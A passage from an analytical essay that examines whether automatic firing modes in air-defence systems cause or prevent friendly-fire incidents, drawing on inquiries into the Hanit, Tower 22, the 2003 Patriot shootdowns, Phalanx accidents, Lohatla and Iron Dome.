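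That belief could have led the officers to choose standby whatever the navy's culture. Suppose they put the chance of a missile attack at one in a million and the other invented figures stay the same. They would then choose automatic mode only if they weighted the losses it prevented more than 500 times as heavily as deaths from a wrong shot. The aircraft nearby were Israeli, so a wrong shot would probably have killed the force's own people too. Given what the officers believed, they could have chosen standby even if they strongly feared Israeli losses.

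Ben Bashat also argued that the missile would have hit even with every system on. Instruments on two other ships had detected it, he said, but had identified it as Israeli jets returning from Lebanon. Maor's panel disagreed and reported that the navy should have prevented the attack. According to Opall-Rome, whose account supports the panel, a radar fault on the Hanit had reduced only its detection range, and the ship was so close to shore that its radar would still have detected the missile if the crew had operated it properly. A Defense News report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Don’t Blame the Ship* said that Barak had intercepted more than 95% of targets in simulations and live tests.

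An operator who made the other ships' error and took the missile for a returning jet would have refused to fire in semi-automatic mode, while an automatic system might have fired because of the missile's speed and course. But given that resemblance, an Israeli jet might also be mistaken for a missile, so the navy's concern for its aircraft was reasonable, even though its estimate of the missile threat was badly wrong.

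### Tower 22

Early on 28 January 2024, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia hit the sleeping quarters at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 other people. The next day, two American officials said the base may have let the drone pass because an American drone was returning at the same time, according to the Associated Press' *Enemy drone that killed American troops in Jordan* (2024). That would have made it another case of a crew holding fire to protect its own aircraft. But a week later, The Washington Post reported an initial military assessment that American forces had probably not detected the drone, perhaps because it flew so low.

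The Army's full inquiry contradicted both early accounts. According to The Washington Post (2025), which obtained a redacted copy, a radar detected an unknown object approaching from the south at about 5:31 a.m., four minutes before the explosion. The watch team was using its surveillance camera to follow the American drone as it came in to land, and nobody assessed the new object. Team members told investigators that they had not seen the attacking drone on their screens. They recalled two objects that they had taken for birds or thought too far away to matter. The returning American drone seems to have distracted the crew, but investigators did not find that anyone had mistaken the attacking drone for it.

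Investigators found other causes. The night crew were exhausted after long shifts, and an enlisted soldier was in charge instead of an officer, so the crew did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions. The radars could not tell whether an object was a drone. About 90 minutes before the attack, the base had received a report that militias were using social media to discuss a strike, and its second-in-command told the watch team to stay vigilant.

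Tower 22 had no weapon that could shoot down a drone, so nobody there had to choose a firing mode. The base had only electronic systems for disabling drones or disrupting their flight. Four months earlier, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East had refused a request for a weapon that could shoot drones down, because troops in the United States needed the only one available to prepare for deployment. With such a weapon, the crew would have had about four minutes to check and approve a shot, so semi-automatic mode might have been enough if someone had been watching. Automatic mode would not have required anyone to notice the attacking drone, but it could have endangered the American drone landing at the same time.

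### Culture and other causes

The best test of whether culture affects the choice of mode would compare crews with the same weapon, threat, orders, staffing and training but different attitudes to losses. The closest comparison is between the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a Navy commander's paper for the Naval War College, notes that the Pentagon considered merging the two projects in the late 1960s. They remained separate, and the services developed very different training, doctrine and habits for systems that Montgomery calls extraordinarily similar. The Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode, which Hawley attributes to overconfidence.

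According to Montgomery, the Navy deliberately puts a person between detection and firing. Aegis ships have a key-operated switch that disables the missile launchers, and crews write the system's automatic rules so that it stops before firing. Operators gave her two reasons. One was a shared understanding that a human, specifically the commanding officer, should always make the decision to use lethal force. The other was distrust of the system, partly because coastlines and unsettled weather can cause false tracks or hide real objects from the radar.

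The belief that the captain should decide is good evidence of a cultural influence, because it is a norm about who should act, regardless of how well the radar works. But comparing the two services cannot separate culture from other causes. Patriot crews defended against ballistic missiles in two wars with Iraq, while Montgomery is writing mainly about ships on peacetime patrols. The services also differ in doctrine and training. Montgomery describes tighter human control than SIPRI, which reports that Aegis crews use the fully automatic mode to defend their own ship against cruise missiles. Both accounts could be right if captains allow that mode only when they expect an attack.

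Montgomery thinks the Navy's restraint is dangerous. Her paper opens with an imagined attack in the South China Sea, in which a destroyer is lost because its crew has set Aegis to wait for permission and the missiles arrive within seconds. The scenario shows how restraint could lead to the loss of a ship, but because it is fictional, it cannot show how often crews would be too slow. She also argues that human judgement is less reliable than policymakers assume. If she is right, removing the human from the decision to fire might reduce wrong shots as well as losses, and the two fears would no longer favour opposite policies.

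If culture responds to losses, the attack on the Stark should have made the Navy readier to fire. According to Sharp's inquiry, commanders modified the rules of engagement afterwards, but its public findings do not describe the changes. Less than 14 months after the attack, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, but the timing alone does not show that the attack made its crew quicker to fire. The battleship USS Missouri apparently had its Phalanx in automatic mode in 1991, but by then the United States was at war with Iraq and the chance of attack was much higher. The Navy did not become permanently less restrained. Montgomery served in the Gulf when Iranian speedboats often harassed American ships, under rules of engagement known from 2008 to 2011 as "disciplined restraint".

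Commanders could prefer automatic mode to protect their own careers if superiors punish officers for being unready but excuse wrong shots. After the Stark attack, Sharp recommended a court-martial for the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed*. The Navy instead reprimanded him and the weapons officer, and both were to leave the service, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*. The Israeli military barred the officer who had switched off Barak from serving on ships and reprimanded the Hanit's captain, according to Katz, in *Halutz wont oust Navy officers*. It also reprimanded the head of naval intelligence but dismissed nobody. Officials told the family of a soldier who died at Tower 22 that four officers faced disciplinary action.

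Punishment does not always follow a deadly attack. On 1 March 2026, in the opening hours of the American war with Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The Army's investigators did not assign blame or recommend discipline, according to ABC News' *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*. They found that no radar or other defence had detected the drone. Families of the dead had criticised the Army's handling of the attack before the report came out, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

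The difference may have arisen because people aboard the Stark and the Hanit and at Tower 22 had missed chances to act, while the crews in Kuwait had no warning. If so, commanders would have an incentive to keep their defences ready. But the officers on the two ships were also criticised for poor supervision and communication, so they were not penalised only for choosing standby. It is also unclear from these cases whether later commanders changed their settings.

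These accounts more often assert than test the claim that a risk-averse culture determines the firing mode. Maor's panel criticised an "inadequate culture" aboard the Hanit, but its example was an officer who switched off defences without telling his captain. Neither the inquiries nor Montgomery's interviews separate the effect of attitudes to losses from the effects of the expected threat, training or orders. The first premise is therefore too broad. Fear of losses makes a force more likely to leave the automatic mode on only if the force expects an attack and does not fear hitting the wrong target more.

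## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet. These incidents test the argument's second and third premises, that an automatic system sometimes takes a friendly aircraft for a threat and that supervisors often fail to stop it. In both shootdowns, Patriot's software misclassified the aircraft as a threat. The missiles aimed at the F/A-18 clearly launched automatically, but a crew with about a minute to decide seems to have fired at the Tornado.

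### From Safeguard to Iraq

Safeguard, the missile defence system whose logic Patriot inherited, needed a person only to give the go-ahead. After that, Hawley writes, the computer controlled the battle. That made sense in a nuclear war, when commanders would have tolerated almost any other risk to stop a warhead. Patriot's developers included the automatic mode because it was available and might help in some Cold War emergencies, but the first guidance for crews was not to use it.

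Patriot began as a defence against aircraft. From 1988 the Army upgraded it to stop short-range ballistic missiles as well, and in January 1991 crews used the automatic mode in combat against Iraqi Scud missiles. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the Army first said that Patriot had intercepted 45 of the 47 Scuds it targeted, but eventually reduced the claim to 24. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied video of 28 engagements and found no destroyed warheads. Arms Control Wonk's *Missile Defender Day* recounts that the celebrated first interception was a mistake, in which a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia fired two interceptors at a false target two days before Iraq launched any missile at the area.

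Crews also reported near misses with friendly aircraft during that war. Hawley writes that the Army nonetheless came to rely on the automatic mode while reducing the training and experience of the people supervising it. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning of the dangers. He says a technical specialist on the Army's later investigation told him the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

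Patriot's task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft, although they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so crews had no reason to shoot at anything the system labelled as an aircraft, and the danger to friendly pilots was that the system would label them as missiles.

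Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, describes seeing signs of this before the invasion, when he was a Texas television reporter attached to a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. The radar screens showed missiles that did not exist and, less often, friendly aircraft marked as missiles. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had almost shot down a Navy F-18.

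One officer sent daily reports of the false tracks to higher command, but Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them for the crews to practise on. A battery in Jordan had already had similar trouble, and nobody had warned the units in Kuwait. *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army information paper (Douglas 2003), likewise reported that Patriot sites in the region had not told one another about the anomalies they saw.

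### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, when it was still 22 March in London, so sources give both dates. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the board of inquiry's findings. The board had the aircraft's data recorder and wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses.

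The Tornado's pilot had just begun to descend towards the base. The crew of a nearby Patriot battery were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no answer. The crew launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at about 17,900 feet (5,500 metres) and killed both airmen instantly.

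The aircraft's descent had matched the stored criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and broader criteria also match more friendly flight paths. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis, suggests that the breadth had a purpose, since the Army deploys Patriot around the world and needs it to recognise a wide range of missiles.

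A reply to the IFF query would have prevented the misclassification. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used two kinds of IFF, encrypted Mode 4 and unencrypted Mode 1. The Tornado's ground crew had successfully tested Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during its mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Patriot battery could not use Mode 1 instead because it had not loaded the codes.

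Another unit might have recognised the aircraft, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked a wider picture of the airspace. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked on its own, not that it fired without an order.

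The flight procedures did not protect the Tornado either. It followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. The airmen could have used the procedure for aircraft with broken IFF only if they had known about the fault.

Sources conflict over the firing mode. The board wrote that the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide whether to engage, which suggests that Patriot needed their approval to fire. Hawley (2007) wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report, that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. He later blamed both shootdowns on the Army's use of automatic mode. The board's figure is probably more reliable because Hawley mentions his only in passing, although his team had read the American inquiries.

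The accounts of the battery's mode would be consistent if it was in automatic mode only for ballistic missiles. The crew would then have had to approve a shot at an anti-radiation missile. No public source confirms this, but if it is right, the crew accepted the system's mistake about the Tornado, and semi-automatic mode failed to prevent the shootdown. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But Patriot training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

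### The F-16

The next incident took place on the afternoon of 24 March, at 7:40 a.m. US Eastern time according to CNN's *F-16 Hits Patriot Missile Site in Southern Iraq* (2003). Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf had locked on to an F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

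Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the crew had left the battery on automatic while they took cover, and that the radar had misidentified the F-16 as an enemy. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew was sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire. The official summaries do not mention an absent crew. The Defense Science Board wrote only that the American aircraft fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

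The battery launched nothing, so the incident was friendly fire by the pilot, not by an automatic weapon. It is unclear how close Patriot came to firing. The Los Angeles Times described the radar lock as preparation for a launch, but a Patriot radar tracks many objects that the system never engages. If the press reports are right, though, the battery was in automatic mode with no supervisor to stop a launch.

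The pilot had reason to be nervous. The military historian Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in an article on the military affairs website Trench Art, wrote that many allied pilots thought Patriot a greater danger than any Iraqi anti-aircraft missile. Several pilots had released radar-reflecting chaff, manoeuvred hard or called for help to break a Patriot battery's lock on them. The Air Force maintained that the F-16 pilot had not known the radar was American, but another F-16 pilot said, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." Misidentifying a friendly aircraft can therefore cause damage even before an interceptor is launched.

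### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers in standby but leave the control systems in automatic mode.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another F/A-18 pilot were returning from central Iraq to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Below them, Patriot units were protecting American troops advancing on Baghdad past Karbala. Intelligence officers had told the battalion to expect heavy attacks there with chemical warheads, Riggs reports. His sources, Hawley's account and the summary of US Central Command's investigation reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) together give this sequence:

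1. One battery reported an incoming ballistic missile to the battalion's command post, which also marked the track as a missile.
2. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detected what seemed to be the same missile. Its system predicted that the missile would land on the battery itself.
3. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."
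4. The second battery was in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so two interceptors launched as soon as a launcher was ready.
5. An interceptor hit White's aircraft and killed him.

White radioed that he had seen two launches, and he tried to evade the missiles. They destroyed his jet in less than ten seconds, his father said in interviews quoted in *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, NBC News Clone's copy of a 2004 news report.

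The standby rule gave the crews a pause before firing, but it did not require a separate decision to fire, as semi-automatic mode would have. The soldiers could have pressed a tab on the console to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. According to Riggs's sources, the interceptors had launched before anyone could check.

Whether a separate decision to fire would have saved White depends on what the tactical director intended. Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare the launchers and either did not know or had forgotten that they would fire. Central Command's summary suggests that the command post meant to fire. In the passage quoted by NBC News Clone, the investigators wrote that the staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and ordered the battery "to launch status", violating the proper procedures. The Washington Post reported the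 order as one to launch two missiles. If the staff had already decided to shoot, they would probably have approved the engagement in semi-automatic mode too.

The matching reports made the operators at both batteries and the command post "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", according to the summary. But the reports were good confirmation only if they did not share a cause. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* offers a related hypothesis, that two similar radars following one aircraft can create a "ghost" missile between them. If something like this happened, the second battery's report may have come from the same fault and provided no independent check.

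It is uncertain whether the software misread White's F/A-18 or followed an object that did not exist. Central Command's summary and Hawley's 2007 report both describe operators mistaking the jet for a missile. In Hawley's later account, the track was false, and the interceptor's seeker found the jet after failing to find a missile. According to Riggs, investigators could not replay the engagement accurately because none of the battalion's electronic data recorders were working.

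The other F/A-18 survived a similar error. As it flew on, officers at a battery about 100 miles to the south saw its symbol change from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. They had orders to launch, Riggs's sources said, but they were farther back and had more time, so they waited and examined the flight data. The next day, officers at the battery that had shot down White saw 15 ballistic missiles, probably friendly aircraft, on their screen at once and lost contact with the command post. They had authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the system.

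These two refusals are as relevant to the third premise as the shootdown. The crews had the same equipment and much the same training, but in one case they had more time and in the other they had just learned how wrong the system could be. Judging whether supervisors can make such refusals reliably requires research on vigilance as well as cases like these.

| Aircraft | Patriot's mode | What started the firing | Result |
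|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 23 March | Disputed, but probably semi-automatic for this kind of target | Probably the crew, after the system misclassified the aircraft | Two airmen killed |
| F-16, 24 March | Automatic, according to press reports | Patriot did not fire; the F-16 pilot did | Patriot radar damaged |
| F/A-18, 2 April | Automatic for ballistic missiles | The system, after an officer ordered the launchers to ready | One airman killed |

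### Identification, isolation and trust

The official investigations agreed on much of what went wrong but weighted the causes differently. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command attributed the Tornado's misidentification to its failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". The British board also cited the transponder, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and isolation, and the planning of the airspace. The board's broader explanation is more convincing because, although a working transponder would have saved the Tornado, a missing IFF reply is foreseeable, and the system treated it as evidence of an enemy missile.

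IFF had failed often enough before the war for planners to expect trouble. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Army's own lessons-learned briefing, described by Government Executive, called electronic identification unreliable. In earlier exercises, so many systems had sent queries that they overloaded the aircraft's transponders, so adding more radars that check for friends can make each check less reliable.

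Poor communications made identification even harder. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", with its battalion headquarters as its closest contact and sometimes only a weak link to it. The board recommended better sharing of data among Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft. This would probably have helped the Tornado, because the crew that fired on it had no one to correct them. It is less clear that it would have helped the F/A-18, because the batteries and the command post were in contact and reinforced each other's mistake. A link to a different kind of sensor would have been more useful there than a link to another Patriot radar.

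The Defense Science Board also criticised how the Army operated Patriot. The procedures were "largely automatic", and operators had learned to trust the software. They might need to do so under a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days they engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (flights by one aircraft), or over 4,000 for each missile engaged. The board recommended giving operators more control.

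Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory looked further into why the crews trusted the system and found a culture that emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Operational tests had shown that Patriot's automatic logic could misclassify tracks, but developers had not fully corrected the problem and training did not cover it. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions and tested them on whether they could complete set drills.

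In passages that Hawley quotes, the Army's board of inquiry criticised a "blind faith in technology" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. According to the lessons-learned briefing, Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had become worse at keeping track of all the aircraft around them.

Hawley warns against blaming the crews, since they did what the Army had taught them. He calls their excessive reliance on the system "automation misuse", but traces it to earlier decisions by designers, trainers and commanders. Over 25 years, Patriot had changed from a weapon that people operated to one they mostly supervised, without a matching change in how the Army chose and trained crews.

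Fear of losses only partly explains this culture. The crews expected chemical attacks, and one battery commander told Riggs that a missile could cause mass casualties. But many of them also believed that automatic fire posed little danger to friendly aircraft. A force that believes this does not have to weigh its own losses against a wrong shot, so it can leave the automatic mode on even if it fears both.

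### Nine missiles and two aircraft

American Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the war. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* counts all nine missiles as destroyed. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the missile engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. Postol had been sceptical in April 2003 because the claims made in 1991 were exaggerated, but the board could draw on observations from other sensors.

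Patriot's benefit was probably large. Army commanders credited the first interception, on 20 March, with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters in Kuwait, according to Riggs. Iraq's ballistic missiles killed no one in the coalition and caused no damage, but they were slower and easier targets than the Scuds of 1991. Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, and Patriot did not engage 14 of them. Of those 14, four were out of range and one exploded soon after launch. The Army did not fully explain the other nine, but at least three may have been heading for places where they posed no threat. Patriot shot down no cruise missiles.

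Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, which is 18%, a figure that Hawley's 2007 report calls an unacceptable fratricide rate. This rate is a share of engagements, not the chance that Patriot would shoot down a given flight, so it depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Patriot had still shot down two aircraft, the rate would have been about 2% with 100 Iraqi missiles engaged and 100% with none, although the pilots would have been in just as much danger.

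The risk to pilots has to be measured against how often they were exposed to Patriot batteries. The two shootdowns took place among about 41,000 sorties, but many flights passed several batteries while others passed none. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could lead to a shootdown. Both the 18% figure and any rate per sortie are based on only two shootdowns and leave out near misses.

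The 18% figure also cannot be used to tell whether Patriot was more likely to hit a friendly aircraft in automatic than in semi-automatic mode. It combines a shootdown that was almost certainly an automatic launch with one that a crew probably approved, and nobody has published which modes were used in the nine successful engagements.

### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission from its controller. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a battery to ask, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. The batteries launched no more missiles, and luckily there were no more incoming ones they needed to stop. Trench Art gives a somewhat different account, in which commanders barred fully automatic launcher modes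 and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF. Commanders may have done both. The Air Force still had to authorize any Patriot shot when Hawley wrote in 2017.

The lessons-learned briefing of July 2003 recommended operating Patriot manually. Some units made launcher standby their normal practice after the war, despite its role in White's death. The Army then added a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, the system cannot engage a track until an operator explicitly consents, a separate decision that was missing on 2 April.

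The Army also gave battalions satellite radios and revised the software for identifying and classifying tracks. It tried moving the decision to fire from the two people in a battery's control van to a larger team at the battalion command post, which would have more information. It added situations like those of 2003 to training, and instructors taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right.

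Tests suggest that these measures did not solve the problem. The Army developed a major software update, Post-Deployment Build 6, partly to correct the faults seen in Iraq, and tested it with a Patriot unit in 2006. Hawley's team found that simulated fratricides, and the dropped or wrongly matched tracks that can cause them, were still "all-too-frequent". The unit had completed its training sessions without reaching the required standard, so it is hard to tell the software's faults from the crew's. But crews in a war may also be poorly trained. According to Hawley's report, those who requested the software's release mostly ignored these problems.

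Training improved less than the equipment. Hawley's team demonstrated a course in which experts coached crews through difficult situations, with good results. Units could then acquire the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. It also kept moving soldiers to other posts before they could become expert. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's head of operational testing, said in a comment Hawley quoted in 2011 that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

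By 2017 training was still not substantially longer, and Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 continued to occur in tests of new Patriot software. They were especially common when a test departed from its script and presented operators with something new. He argued that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its setting. Trench Art notes unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot battery shot down one of Ukraine's own F-16s in August 2024. Nobody can tell whether the old faults played a part without knowing whether the shootdown happened and which mode the battery was in.

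## Close-in guns and interceptors that fired at the wrong target

Discussions of automatic weapons often cite several other accidents alongside the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. In most of them, a person gave the order to fire, a part broke, or too little has been published to tell what happened. Official sources confirm that the weapon was in automatic mode in only one, when the frigate USS Jarrett hit the battleship USS Missouri in 1991. These accidents are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests for the argument's second premise, that automatic systems sometimes treat friendly objects as threats.

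### USS Jarrett and a cloud of chaff

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, the battleship Missouri was shelling Iraqi forces in Kuwait. Its crew launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips, as a decoy for missiles. Jarrett was two to three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode. The gun fired a short burst at the chaff, and some of the rounds flew on and hit Missouri. The US Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* reports that Missouri's executive officer estimated four hits. All but one bounced off, leaving dents. The other went through thin metal and across a guest berth.

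Sources disagree about when the burst was fired. The Pentagon's account places it early that morning, during the engagement in which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down an Iraqi missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it in the afternoon, after Gloucester had left. The crew of another destroyer, HMS Exeter, had seen smoke ashore and warned that a missile was probably coming, but the smoke came from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. Naval Gazing also treats the burst and the shootdown as separate events, following Paul Stilwell, who wrote the most detailed account.

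The later time is more likely because The War Zone gives a specific cause for the second alarm, while the Pentagon was mainly tracing who had come into contact with depleted uranium ammunition, so the exact time mattered little. If the later time is right, there was no missile, and a mistaken warning from one ship led a second to launch decoys, which triggered the gun on a third.

The Pentagon reports no casualties, while Naval Gazing says one man was slightly injured. The Navy's statement, issued more than six months after the war, mentioned only "superficial damage".

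It is also unclear why the gun fired. An earlier version of the US Department of Defense report called the cause an "anomaly", and the later version says that the gun malfunctioned "for some reason", but neither identifies a fault. Chaff slows down quickly and drifts with the wind, so a gun set to engage fast objects on course for its own ship should normally ignore it. Either the gun misread the radar return or its criteria were loose enough to include the chaff.

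Jarrett's crew had an override, but it was probably of little use. The early Phalanx fired 50 rounds a second, so the burst may have ended before anyone could react. The crew had a better chance of preventing the accident beforehand, for example by blocking the gun from firing in Missouri's direction. Checking Missouri's identity would not have helped, because the gun was aiming at the chaff in front of the battleship.

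Missouri's crew had been more cautious with their own guns that morning. According to The War Zone, they switched their four Phalanxes from standby to automatic only when the Iraqi missile was on its way. They had enough warning to do this when needed, so the later finding that one of the guns was tracking the missile does not show that the crew had left it in automatic mode.

### A death during gunnery practice

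On 11 October 1989, the amphibious ships USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima were holding a gunnery exercise about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. Projectiles or fragments from El Paso's Phalanx killed Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, Iwo Jima's navigator, and injured another sailor. The Navy confirmed at the time that the objects came from the gun but could not identify them.

A version that circulates widely online says the gun shot down a target drone, then fired again at the falling wreckage with Iwo Jima in the line of fire. This is plausible, because falling wreckage can still be moving fast towards the ship. But the Navy's first account, as the press reported it, did not mention a second burst or specify the gun's mode. The rounds could also have simply missed the drone after an operator ordered the gun to fire. It is therefore documented that El Paso's Phalanx killed someone,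 but not that its automatic mode made an error.

### The jet towing the target

The Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack jet on 4 June 1996, during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The jet was towing a target for Yugiri's Phalanx to shoot at. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from Yugiri picked them up within minutes. According to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*, early reports blamed a mechanical failure in the gun, but the cause was human error. Naval Gazing explains that the radar locked on to the jet instead of the target, and the operator gave the order to fire before the jet had flown clear.

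The gun had accurately tracked a real aircraft, but the wrong one. Phalanx does not use IFF, so the operator had to tell the jet from the target. He was also under pressure to act quickly, because the exercise was testing how fast the ship could respond to an air threat.

How much he could have done depends on the length of the tow cable. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the jet, while a Japanese defence official said 100 metres. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, a gap of 2.5 miles would have put the target 23 seconds behind the jet, and a gap of 100 metres about half a second.

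The American figure of 2.5 miles makes more sense. If the jet flew directly over the ship, a cable that long would have let it leave the gun's 2,000-yard range on one side just before the target entered on the other, so the operator would only have had to wait before firing. With a 100-metre cable, the jet would have been in range whenever the target was, and the exercise would have been dangerous however careful the operator was.

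According to Naval Gazing, this friendly jet was the only thing a Phalanx had shot down before 2024, apart from test and training targets. But an operator gave the order, so the case counts as a failure of human approval.

### A broken gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at the Lohatla training centre. The first reports described a computerised weapon out of control. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) repeated a newspaper's account that the gun swung wildly and fired hundreds of explosive shells until its magazines were empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) raised a software glitch as a possible cause.

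The official account is very different. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, his statement to parliament as defence minister, Lekota (2007) said that the crews had set their guns to manual. Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, facing targets on the ground. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots along the row in less than a second.

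An army board of inquiry found that a connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign.

*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police ruled out both software and negligence. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disagreed about negligence. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside its permitted arc and should be a standard precaution. His account is compatible with a gearbox failure, because a broken gearbox could explain why the gun swung and missing end-stops could explain why it swung so far.

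In either case, no computer chose the soldiers as a target. Lekota explained that in the gun's other mode, "electric", a computer keeps the barrels within set limits. Those limits might have protected the crews, unless the broken gearbox had also made them ineffective. The Lohatla accident shows that a powered gun can kill people when it breaks, but it is not evidence that automatic target selection goes wrong.

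### Iron Dome and gunfire

Late on 25 March 2018, Israel's Iron Dome launched interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza, where Hamas was holding an exercise. No rocket was in the air. *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) reports 10 interceptors, while *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (Gross) reports about 20. Each interceptor cost around $50,000. Sirens sent thousands of people to shelters, and Israeli tanks then shelled two Hamas positions, possibly because the military mistakenly believed the gunfire had been aimed at Israel.

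Brigadier General Zvika Haimovich, the head of Israel's air defences, denied any human or technical error. The military had made the system more sensitive because it expected unrest along the border. The software classified the gunfire as a rocket heading for an Israeli community, and Haimovich said, "we had five seconds to decide." He added that the battery commander had made the right decision. His account suggests that the system was in semi-automatic mode and that the commander accepted a false classification because he had little time to question it. But Haimovich did not name the mode, and letting an automatic launch proceed could also count as a decision.

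The military already knew that gunfire could trigger the system. In November 2015, after upgrades made Iron Dome more sensitive, a battery launched one interceptor at gunfire in Gaza, according to Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015). The interceptor exploded in the air when it became clear there was no target.

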